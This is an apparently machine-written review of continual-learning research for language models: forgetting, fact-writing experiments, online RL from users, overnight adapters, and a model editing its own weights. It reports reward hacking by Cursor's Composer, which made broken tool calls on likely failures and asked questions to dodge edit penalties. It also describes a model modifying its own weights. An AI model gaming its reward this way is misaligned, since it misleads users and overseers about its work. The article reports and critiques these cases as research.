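ΔL<sub>old</sub> ≈ *g*ᵀΔθ

Suppose a model had only two weights and the gradient of its loss on the old data was *g* = (2, −1). If new training raised both weights by 0.1, the old loss would rise by about 0.1. Ordinary training on new data does not take this increase into account. Over many steps, the increases can add up until the model has lost the old material, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

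*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) describes replay as the dominant remedy for overwriting. Replay mixes stored examples of old material, or substitutes generated by an older copy of the model, into the new training data. Other methods penalise moving weights or outputs away from their earlier values. A designer can also give each task its own module, such as an adapter, but the software then has to pick the right module for each request. Newer methods train the model partly on answers it generated itself, which tends to change its behaviour less than training on text from other sources.

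Forgetting often grows with learning. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued the pre-training of several models on slices of web text. Checkpoints that gained more knowledge also lost more, in nearly equal amounts, regardless of the model, learning rate or LoRA rank. A low forgetting score therefore means little by itself, because a model that learns almost nothing also tends to forget little.

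### Writing invented facts one at a time

Charles O'Neill, of the model-hosting company Baseten, tested accumulation directly in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*. The main experiments taught Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, 247 single-sentence facts about things that do not exist. One of them is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Each fact came with five types of question:

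| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is odd about its response to temperature? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it in extreme cold? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn a solid piece into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Does cooling make it melt or freeze? | Melt |

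The standard of comparison was the original model with the fact in its prompt, which answered 75% to 99% of questions correctly, depending on the question type. Without the fact, it answered 1% to 7% correctly.

O'Neill graded every answer twice. The strict grade requires the conclusion the question asks for, while the lenient grade also allows a statement that implies it. If a model answers the flask question by repeating that Zorvathine melts in the cold, its answer passes only the lenient grade. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model recites a fact without using it.

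"Bare-statement" training repeats a sentence stating the fact in two simple framings. "Study" training uses paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications, and contrasts with what one would normally expect. After only 24 steps of bare-statement training, the model recalled 97% of the facts, but it correctly answered only 21% to 23% of the counterfactual questions, and training for up to 192 steps did not help. Study training raised that score to between 45% and 50%, with somewhat lower recall. On composition questions, the model answered 40% correctly after bare-statement training, 60% after study training, and 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

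The study material includes worked conclusions, but these probably did not just teach the model how to answer. In a controlled comparison on 32 facts, training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact cut the gap between reciting and using it from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training on examples that drew conclusions led to scores 8.7 points lower than training on the varied prompts. An operator who wants a model to use a new fact can therefore state it in many ways without first working out its consequences.

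O'Neill then wrote 20 facts in sequence, training a LoRA adapter for each and merging it into the model before starting on the next. Just after writing, the model correctly answered 65% of questions about bare-statement facts. By the end of the sequence, it correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier bare-statement facts and 46% about earlier facts from study training. These figures exclude counterfactual questions. With a second set of facts, bare-statement retention had fallen to 2% by the fifth write. In a run of 100 writes, retention of study facts kept falling before levelling off at 25% to 28%, so some knowledge does accumulate.

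### What is left of a forgotten fact

A model may answer wrongly because the fact is no longer in its weights or because the question no longer retrieves it. To distinguish these, O'Neill measured the probability the model gave the fact's original sentence *s* before the fact was written, just after, and at the end of the sequence.

*R* = [log *p*<sub>end</sub>(*s*) − log *p*<sub>before</sub>(*s*)] / [log *p*<sub>after</sub>(*s*) − log *p*<sub>before</sub>(*s*)]

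*R* is 1 if the whole increase survives and 0 if none does. Among facts that failed every question after 20 writes, the median *R* was 0.57 for bare statements and 0.67 for study. Both figures are corrected for the boost that the surrounding training gives any similar sentence. Only three study facts failed every question, so the 0.67 is based on very little data.

In the bare-statement model, 70% of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained the newest fact, so a question about the first fact often got an answer about the twentieth. O'Neill concludes that later writes redirect questions and leave the older facts stored but inaccessible. The evidence is consistent with this, although *R* measures only the probability the model assigns to one sentence. It shows that a trace of the fact remains, but not that the knowledge is usable.

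Facts stored in a model's weights are hard for the model to retrieve even when nothing has overwritten them. O'Neill wrote 14 pairs of facts and asked 47 questions that each required both facts in a pair. The model answered 91% correctly with both facts in its prompt and 32% with both in its weights, though it could use most of the facts individually. When asked to state a fact it had learned, it produced the right content 34% of the time. Software can search a text store for a missing fact, but no comparable search exists for weights.

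The model's ability to use its prompt declined much less. Across 20 study writes, accuracy on new facts placed in the prompt fell from 83% to 74%. When the prompt contained a study fact the model had forgotten, it answered questions about that fact correctly 77% to 80% of the time.

### Damage from later writes

The 46% and 1% results differ both in how the model was trained on the early facts and in how it was trained on the later ones, because each result used the same kind of training throughout. O'Neill separated these two differences with 24 new facts, each followed by ten further writes. The table gives the share of questions the model still answered correctly, counting only those it first got right under both methods.

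| How the early fact was written | After ten bare-statement writes | After ten study writes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Study | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing how the later facts were written made a difference of 37.6 points, while changing this for the early fact made almost none. Part of the difference is general damage to the model. Even with the fact in its prompt, the model scored 45.5 points lower after bare-statement writes than after study writes.

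The formula *g*ᵀΔθ predicted the immediate effect of an update well (correlation 0.795) but not what the model would have forgotten by the end of the sequence (correlation −0.258), so it is a poor guide to which updates to block. When O'Neill removed the part of each update that the formula identified as harmful, retention improved by 1.4 points, no more than when he removed a random part of the same size.

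General abilities were easier to protect than earlier facts. O'Neill also wrote facts by context distillation, the method used to train cartridges. When the teacher was the latest updated model, the score on general tests fell by 31 points after 20 writes, and the model retained 21% of earlier facts. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the original model, the general score rose by two points and retention was 54%. In bare-statement training, a penalty on changes in the model's outputs reduced the drop on general tests from 66 points to five and raised retention from 1% to 36%.

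Restarting from the original model did not restore lost facts. Every 20 writes, O'Neill distilled all the facts so far into a new copy of the original model. After 100 writes, the general score was 12 points higher than without this step, but retention was 25%, compared with 28% without it. O'Neill has no explanation for why training on all the facts again does not make them retrievable.

These are small models learning short facts in a single style. Weights can hold a huge number of usable facts, since models learn that many in pre-training. The difficulty is adding facts in many small, separate steps. O'Neill did not test sparse memory finetuning, which confines each write to a few slots and might interfere less.

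### Eight methods under one protocol

Facts are only part of what a model might have to learn in service. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers led from UC Berkeley ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B through the same sequences of tasks. After each stage *i* they tested the model on every stage *j*, which gives a table of scores *R*<sub>i,j</sub>, where row 0 is the original model. With *K* stages, two averages summarise it:

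Backward transfer = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ<sub>k=1…K−1</sub> (*R*<sub>K,k</sub> − *R*<sub>k,k</sub>)

Forward transfer = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ<sub>k=2…K</sub> (*R*<sub>k−1,k</sub> − *R*<sub>0,k</sub>)

Backward transfer is negative when later training worsens performance on earlier tasks. Forward transfer measures whether training so far helps with a stage the model hasn't reached yet.

| Method | What it updates | Main result |
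|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt, through repeated rewriting and testing | Learned fast, forgot most |
| ACE | A playbook of notes in the prompt | Similar, slightly steadier |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All weights, from right answers | Barely learned changed facts |
| SDFT | All weights, with the previous version as teacher | Kept skills best, barely learned changed facts |
| GRPO | All weights, from rewards for right answers | Best of the weight updates at changed facts, poor with noisy rewards |
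| SDPO | All weights, from its own better and worse answers | Kept skills, learned some changed facts |
| Cartridges | A small trained attachment | Stable, learned little |
| In-Place Test-Time Training | Parts of some MLPs, reset between inputs | Stable, learned little |

The first sequence had three unrelated tasks: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Forgetting therefore doesn't require a weight update, since a rewritten prompt can lose old instructions too. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they began.

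SDFT's teacher changes with each stage, and a changing teacher did serious harm in O'Neill's experiments. The results most likely differ because SDFT's training was short. Its three stages of about 16 training steps each may be too few for the damage to build up.

Another sequence used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, with a separate set of unchanged facts as a check. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, though its optimiser had feedback from a validation set that contained such facts. Many of the "changes" were only reformatting. With these included, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but it stayed flat once the researchers filtered them out. After filtering, supervised fine-tuning and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts by the last stage, compared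 with 0.17 for the original model.

The benchmark is better evidence of what short, low-compute updates achieve than of what each method could do with more training. Each weight-update method had about 16 steps to learn 500 facts, whereas O'Neill used 24 to 192 steps for each fact. The cartridges were also trained on only 8,192 conversations for up to 1,484 articles, while Laguna and colleagues used far more conversations for a single long document.

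In a third sequence, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. It trained on the reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. Cartridges stayed at 55% to 58%, and SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. GRPO did badly, probably because share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report, so the reward reinforces wrong answers. Each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would score 62% or better on 50 reports about 6% of the time.

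*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents ImprintBench, a benchmark that draws on news events, changes to open-source software interfaces, and users' evolving personal histories. It tests whether a system acquires new information, replaces outdated beliefs, understands indirect references, combines new facts with old ones, brings up relevant facts without being asked, and recognises what it does not know. Systems that retrieve text and systems that train weights both had systematic failures, so retrieval does not solve the whole problem, even where it makes each fact easy to find.

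### Drift in adapters and n-gram tables

Updates also interfere with each other more or less depending on where an operator writes them. Wu used seven word-form tasks, each in a different language, to compare training the n-gram table with two ways of using LoRA. One kept training a single adapter across all the tasks, and the other trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model. Wu measured representation drift, the relative change in the model's activations on fixed texts.

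| | N-gram table | Shared adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on general mathematics text after one task | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| The same after seven tasks | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Average drift on the earlier tasks' own inputs | 39% | 38% | 30% |
| Test items right after seven tasks | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 128 (71 before training) | 68 | 32 | 94 |

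With the table, drift on general text stopped growing after the first task. Later tasks still moved the activations, but the movements largely cancelled out. For most general text, the model also never reads the rows that a task changes. It does read them for text from earlier tasks, because every example shares the same chat-formatting tokens and each new task rewrites the rows for those tokens. Across the seven tasks, forgetting correlated with drift on a task's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85), while drift on general text did not predict it.

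A method can avoid forgetting by learning little. On Northern Sami, the first language, the table version got 13 of 64 items right just after training and 13 at the end. The shared adapter fell from 32 to 22, a large loss, but still finished with the higher score.

Wu argues that a model that learns indefinitely should write only to the table, since damage to the base model would otherwise build up without limit. The results support using the table to keep the base stable, but merged adapters were best at retaining what the model learned. The merged version also drifted a long way yet solved more mathematics problems, mainly because more of its answers came in a readable format, so drift is not always harmful. These results come from one training run with the tasks in one order.

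### Leaving the weights alone

If a model loses facts stored in its weights but can still use facts placed in its prompt, an operator could store what the system learns as text and never update the model. *Learning on the Job* tests this with customer-service agents at a simulated bank. Employees of The Memory Company wrote the paper and used the company's own memory system.

The agent handled 97 tasks, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it wrote a short rule for handling similar situations, which it could look up later. One version learned only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with success-or-failure feedback alone and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from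 24.8% to 39.7%.

The rules also worked for a model that had not written them. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with the rules Mistral Large wrote. A LoRA adapter cannot move between models like this because its matrices fit only the network it was trained on.

These gains come from repeating the same tasks. When the agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet it did no better than without memory. The feedback was always correct, unlike much of what real customers provide. Even with text memory, when Mistral Large had learned from corrections and solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The study shows that an agent can improve with frozen weights, but it doesn't compare that agent with one whose weights are updated.

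Dorovatas and colleagues object that storing text alone will not be enough for a model in long-term use. They argue that the store either keeps growing or has to discard details, that models get worse as their prompts get longer, and that a frozen model cannot adapt if its work changes fundamentally. They propose storing experience outside the model and training the weights only occasionally, to improve general skills, but they have not tested this design experimentally. O'Neill's periodic retraining was similar and failed to retain individual facts, though Dorovatas and colleagues would keep those facts in the external store.

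The case for changing weights is stronger for skills. The Berkeley researchers also tested agents on chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the last. Qwen-8B completed none of the three-step chains before fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs, and 40.0% afterward. A playbook of notes raised the larger Qwen-32B's completion rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Because the models differ, these results don't show which method works better, but the smaller model did gain an ability through fine-tuning that it had lacked.

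In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues combine prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning. The prompt absorbs the details of a task quickly, while reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. They call the prompt "fast weights", although it is text and changing it doesn't alter any stored parameter. On reasoning tasks, the combination needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone did, and it reached a higher final score. Its output distribution also stayed up to 70% closer to the base model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the tasks kept changing, the combined method continued to learn after reinforcement learning alone had stalled.

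Staying close to the base model is promising, because damage to general abilities rose with divergence from it across O'Neill's experiments. But it is not a guarantee, since the penalty that rescued bare-statement training did not reduce that divergence. O'Neill studied separate facts, while Tiwari and colleagues studied reasoning, and nobody has yet shown that a skill written into the weights becomes unreachable in the way a fact does.

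## How do models learn from their users, or change their own weights, once in service?

The experiments on accumulated updates used facts and tasks that researchers had chosen in advance. A model in service can also be trained on what its users do with its answers. The clearest commercial example is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its maker retrains one of those models several times a day.

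### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day in total. The user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions.

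A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. The filter looked at 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changes the weights of the Tab model itself, through reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

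0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward in the real system also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model proposes jumping to another part of the code.

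Training uses the policy gradient:

∇<sub>θ</sub>E[*R*] = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward and π<sub>θ</sub> gives the probability of each action under the weights θ. A step in this direction makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The average on the right must be taken over the current model's actions, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new model to users to collect more data. Releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In its account, Cursor mentions no tests between training a checkpoint and releasing it.

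The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

The open-source project RLinf has built a similar loop, described in *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who stops to think trains the model to make fewer suggestions. GitHub also trains its current edit-suggestion model with reinforcement learning, but updates it through successive releases.

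### Composer's five-hour cycle

Tab makes short suggestions. Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
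3. A training step adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours. Users get the new checkpoint through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. In a comparison between groups of users, live training of Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses arrive 10.3% sooner.

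Composer's weights stay frozen while each checkpoint is in service. Cursor still trains, tests and releases a model, but does so several times a day instead of every few months. The whole cycle, including testing, therefore has to fit into a few hours. Cursor describes testing for regressions in quality but does not mention safety.

Training on live use gives a model many chances to earn rewards without doing what its users want, a problem called reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. This can happen because policy gradient training makes each failed attempt less likely, which shifts probability to other actions. Broken calls were never penalized, so they could become more common without earning any reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting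 broken calls as failures.

A subtler case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Tab's reward for making no suggestion is deliberately zero, because a suggestion that is likely to succeed earns more. Composer's reward had no such balance, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

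Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model serves real users than in a simulated test, which just records a higher score. They say that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and it failed in both of their examples. The company found the second problem through its own monitoring of edit rates. Users' behaviour can also fail to reveal a fault, since an edit that stays in the code looks like a success even if it contains an undiscovered bug.

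Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A programmer's reactions would then change only their organisation's version, whereas they now help change the next checkpoint for everyone who uses it.

### Has a frontier laboratory done this with a general model?

Tab and Composer are specialised models. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. Nothing published in 2026 appears to document one either.

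The nearest candidate for live training is Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In March 2026 Musk promised weekly upgrades to Grok 4.20 and asked users for feedback, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post by BASENOR, a seller of Tesla accessories. The upgrades could come from live training, or just as easily from ordinary fine-tuning or changes to the surrounding software.

SpaceXAI now has access to Cursor's methods. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, and The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that its parent company completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Even so, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) describes the usual sequence of pre-training, reinforcement learning and release for a model still in development that November.

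Others start from the goal of continual learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", which is much more confident than experiments on language models so far justify.

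### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users' replies often show whether an answer was any good. Jin and colleagues used such replies from a fixed log of old conversations, while Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train on them as they arrive. Their system works with OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and sends its requests to a model on a server. The server answers requests, scores earlier answers and trains the weights at the same time. It puts the new weights into service at set points so that users do not have to wait.

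After each reply from the user, a second copy of a language model judges the agent's previous answer. It reads the answer and the user's reply, then outputs a vote of +1, −1 or 0. The system repeats this several times and uses the majority vote as the reward. A user who asks the same question again probably disliked the first answer, and one who writes "that worked" probably liked it.

A single number cannot tell the model *how* to improve. If the user's reply contains a correction, the judge also writes a short hint, such as "check the file first". The system adds this hint *h* to the original prompt *s* and computes how likely each token of the answer would have been with it. This is context distillation again, with the hinted model as the teacher. For each of the four tokens that the unhinted model considered most likely at a given position, training uses the value

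*A*<sub>v</sub> = *w*<sub>v</sub> × clip( log π(*v* | *s* ⊕ *h*) − log π(*v* | *s*), −*C*, *C* )

where *w*<sub>v</sub> is the token's share of the probability that those four tokens had without the hint. Clipping keeps the difference between −*C* and *C*, and *C* is 1 in these experiments.

Suppose the agent is about to start an answer with the symbol for bold text, and a hint asks for plain writing. If adding the hint lowers the symbol's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the difference in logarithms is −1.61, which clipping limits to −1. With a weight of 0.5, *A* is −0.5, and training makes the symbol less likely. If the hint raises an ordinary word's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the difference is 0.69. With a weight of 0.3, *A* is about 0.21, and training makes the word more likely.

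A vague hint can make the teacher favor text the model would be very unlikely to write, which can make training unstable. The judge therefore writes several hints, and the system picks the one that makes the teacher's likely tokens overlap most with the model's own. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, picking a hint at random did no better than using the +1 and −1 rewards alone.

### The student who wants homework in plain prose

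Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users, all played by a language model. A student uses OpenClaw to do mathematics homework, wants to hide that an AI wrote it, and objects to bold text, numbered lists and boxed final answers. A teaching assistant then uses OpenClaw to grade the work and wants at least 100 tokens of detail. A teacher uses it to write comments and wants warm phrases such as "well done!".

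The student's opening message contains only the task. If the answer looks machine-written, the student asks for a revision, and the system trains on that request. To test whether the change lasts, the experiment counts how many sessions pass before the first answer meets the user's wishes in three consecutive sessions. The table gives averages over five runs with a four-billion-parameter model and compares weight updates with Mem0, which stores notes as text and puts relevant ones in the prompt.

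| Simulated user | Weight updates, one model for all three users | Weight updates, separate models | Mem0, separate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 sessions | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

The paper presents weight updates as faster than text memory. When each user has a separate model, the averages are practically equal, and the student would have been better off with text memory. Weight updates are clearly faster only when the three users share a model. The researchers suggest that this is because the users' wishes support one another. Much of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The system takes a training step after every 16 samples, and three users together produce that many in fewer sessions each than one user does alone.

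Weight updates have the advantage of taking up no space in the prompt. But the preferences in this test are simple enough to fit in one sentence, and real users rarely react as consistently as simulated ones. The reward also reflects only the wishes of the person talking to the model. In the shared version, the teaching assistant grades homework with the same model the student has been training to hide an AI's involvement.

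### Training an adapter overnight

When users share one set of weights, their preferences get mixed, and updating the weights after every few messages leaves little time to check each update. An alternative is to give each user a separate adapter and train it while that user sleeps. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) test this approach for programmers who work with an assistant on long projects.

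During the day the assistant keeps new information in its prompt. At night a pipeline processes the conversations in three stages:

1. **Reflection.** Claude Sonnet 4 reads the transcripts three times and extracts separate pieces of information. They may be preferences ("change only what I asked for"), lessons from mistakes, or facts about the project.
2. **Synthesis.** The same model writes 20 short conversations about each piece, in different styles, of the kind the user might have later.
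3. **Training.** Software fine-tunes a rank-16 LoRA adapter on these conversations. The base model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, stays frozen.

The comparison method is compaction. When a conversation gets too long for the prompt, a coding assistant replaces it with a summary, here about one-sixth as long. Dennis and colleagues generated ten programming conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each and wrote 1,146 questions about them. They then extended each project with three more conversations of similar length, compacting before each one. The adapter learned from all four conversations and had to answer with only the question in its prompt.

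| What the model had | Preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| A summary, after three compactions | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| The overnight adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| The full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the loss from compaction came in the first round, when the score fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. The adapter's score stayed between 80% and 82% as conversations accumulated.

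However, compaction is a weak baseline for this test. The assistant could instead save the old transcripts and search them when asked a question, but the experiment doesn't test this. Seventy per cent of the questions are about project facts, such as the name of a tool or the address of a database, which are easy to find by searching. The result does show that a small adapter can hold several hundred details of a project, which is encouraging given O'Neill's difficulties with separate writes.

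The adapter avoids those difficulties because the pipeline never updates it. Instead, the pipeline trains a new adapter from scratch each time on the user's whole history, so no later write can overwrite an earlier one. Training time grows with that history. Training on four conversations took 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer card. Eight conversations would take about twice as long, which is more than a night on the RTX 5090. Dennis and colleagues put the present cost at about $5 per user per night with a rented GPU.

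An automatic pipeline also needs a rule for when to stop training. The usual rule is to stop when the average loss on examples outside the training set starts to rise. Here that happened after the third pass through the data, but the model's answers kept improving until the eighth. A few tokens to which the model gave almost no probability were raising the average, while the median loss closely tracked the failure rate (correlation 0.994). The researchers chose eight passes by checking scores on the test questions themselves, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

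When nobody reviews the material, the pipeline can turn a false statement into training data. In one of the paper's own examples, it extracted from a conversation the lesson that `hmac.new()` does not exist in Python's standard library, although it does, and wrote training examples that use another function. The paper gives the same false statement as an example of the facts it tests, so a model that repeated the mistake would have scored a point. A user might never notice such an error in an adapter. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that errors from the day's conversations can end up in the weights. They did not measure effects on general abilities or on refusals of harmful requests, and they recommend testing every adapter before use.

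A user could train the adapter on their own device, which would keep the conversations private. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) tests training and use on a phone. It starts with an adapter that has learned a task, such as writing news headlines, from many people's records, and adds a second adapter trained on one person's history. The standard benchmark has only one or two test questions per user for most tasks, so the study focuses on the users with the longest histories to measure the second adapter's contribution.

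### SEAL

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a 2025 system from Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, has the model write its own training material, whereas the overnight pipeline uses a separate, stronger model. Given the news that Brenholt Optics has moved to Porto, the model might write several sentences that follow from it, as well as settings for the training run, such as the step size. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the model on that text with those settings.

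A model is not automatically good at writing such lessons, so SEAL first uses reinforcement learning to train it to write lessons that lead to useful updates. The lessons determine what the model is trained on, but the optimiser still computes how each weight changes.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to fix a fault in its behaviour by writing code to change them. The model had to do this without an optimiser, and it could not compute gradients or run a training program.

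The fault was that many of its answers to mathematics problems never ended. In one case the model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Each session began with a report on how the model had done on a set of practice problems. In every turn after that, the model could do one of three things:

- run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, up to 200 times;
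- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both;
- read its hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer, on texts of its choice.

The second and third options shared a budget of 20 runs. The copy that did the reasoning stayed unchanged, so a bad edit could not affect the model's judgement.

To compare two sets of weights, the software had both answer the same problems with the same random seeds. If *g*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when answer *j* to problem *i* is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimated gain over *m* problems with *n* answers each is

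δ = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>j</sub> ( *g*<sub>ij</sub><sup>edited</sup> − *g*<sub>ij</sub><sup>original</sup> )

If the original weights solve a problem in four of eight attempts and the edited ones in six, that problem contributes 0.25.

One session shows how the model worked. The report said that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, under a shorter limit of 4,096, but that 96% of its finished answers were right. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction *u* along which they differed. It edited late layers first, saw in its tests that this made things worse, and moved to layer 8. There it changed two matrices by

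*W* ← *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

so that whatever they had added along *u*, they now added 95% as much. Accuracy on 490 problems that the model had not seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. The software tested each proposed edit once on practice problems that the session could not read, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of the three brought significant gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points on the 490 problems.

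The 6.6-point edit only raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. In this model those layers have a delta-rule memory with a forgetting gate, and a higher bias makes the memory fade faster. That may help the model stop repeating a sentence, and fewer of its answers ran out of tokens after the edit. Finishing more answers is useful, but it is no evidence that the model learned any mathematics. A researcher who suspected this setting could have found a better value by trying a few.

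The paper also reports that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, and describes this as a step towards a model that keeps improving itself. But every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so no edit built on another. Three unrelated edits would come in order of rising accuracy one time in six by chance.

### Repairing a damaged copy

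A failed edit may mean that the model is bad at editing or that no simple edit would help. Fan and colleagues separated these explanations by creating a fault they knew could be fixed. In a copy of the model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times larger than normal. The copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

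The model first identified the early layers as the likely source of the damage, because activations grew rapidly from there on, and several edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times the median in the others. The model capped extreme values at 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others.

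The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the model found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also changing undamaged matrices. Although it had tested the repair only on written mathematics, accuracy on six sets of questions about images rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score.

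The damage was unusually easy to spot because only the strongest noise broke the model, and a simple scan can find weights that large. The researchers also tried noise at 20 and 60 times the normal size, but accuracy barely changed. A fault spread thinly over many weights would be a harder test.

### Why the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks and tools to three smaller models from the same family.

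| Model | Code runs that worked | Paired tests | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10% | 0 | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4B | 88% | 17 | Withdrew its edits | 0% before, 0% after |
| 9B | 63% | 18 | From 47.5% to 0% | 0% before, 0% after |
| 27B | 88% | 15 | From 57.2% to 58.3% | From 0% to 33.0% |

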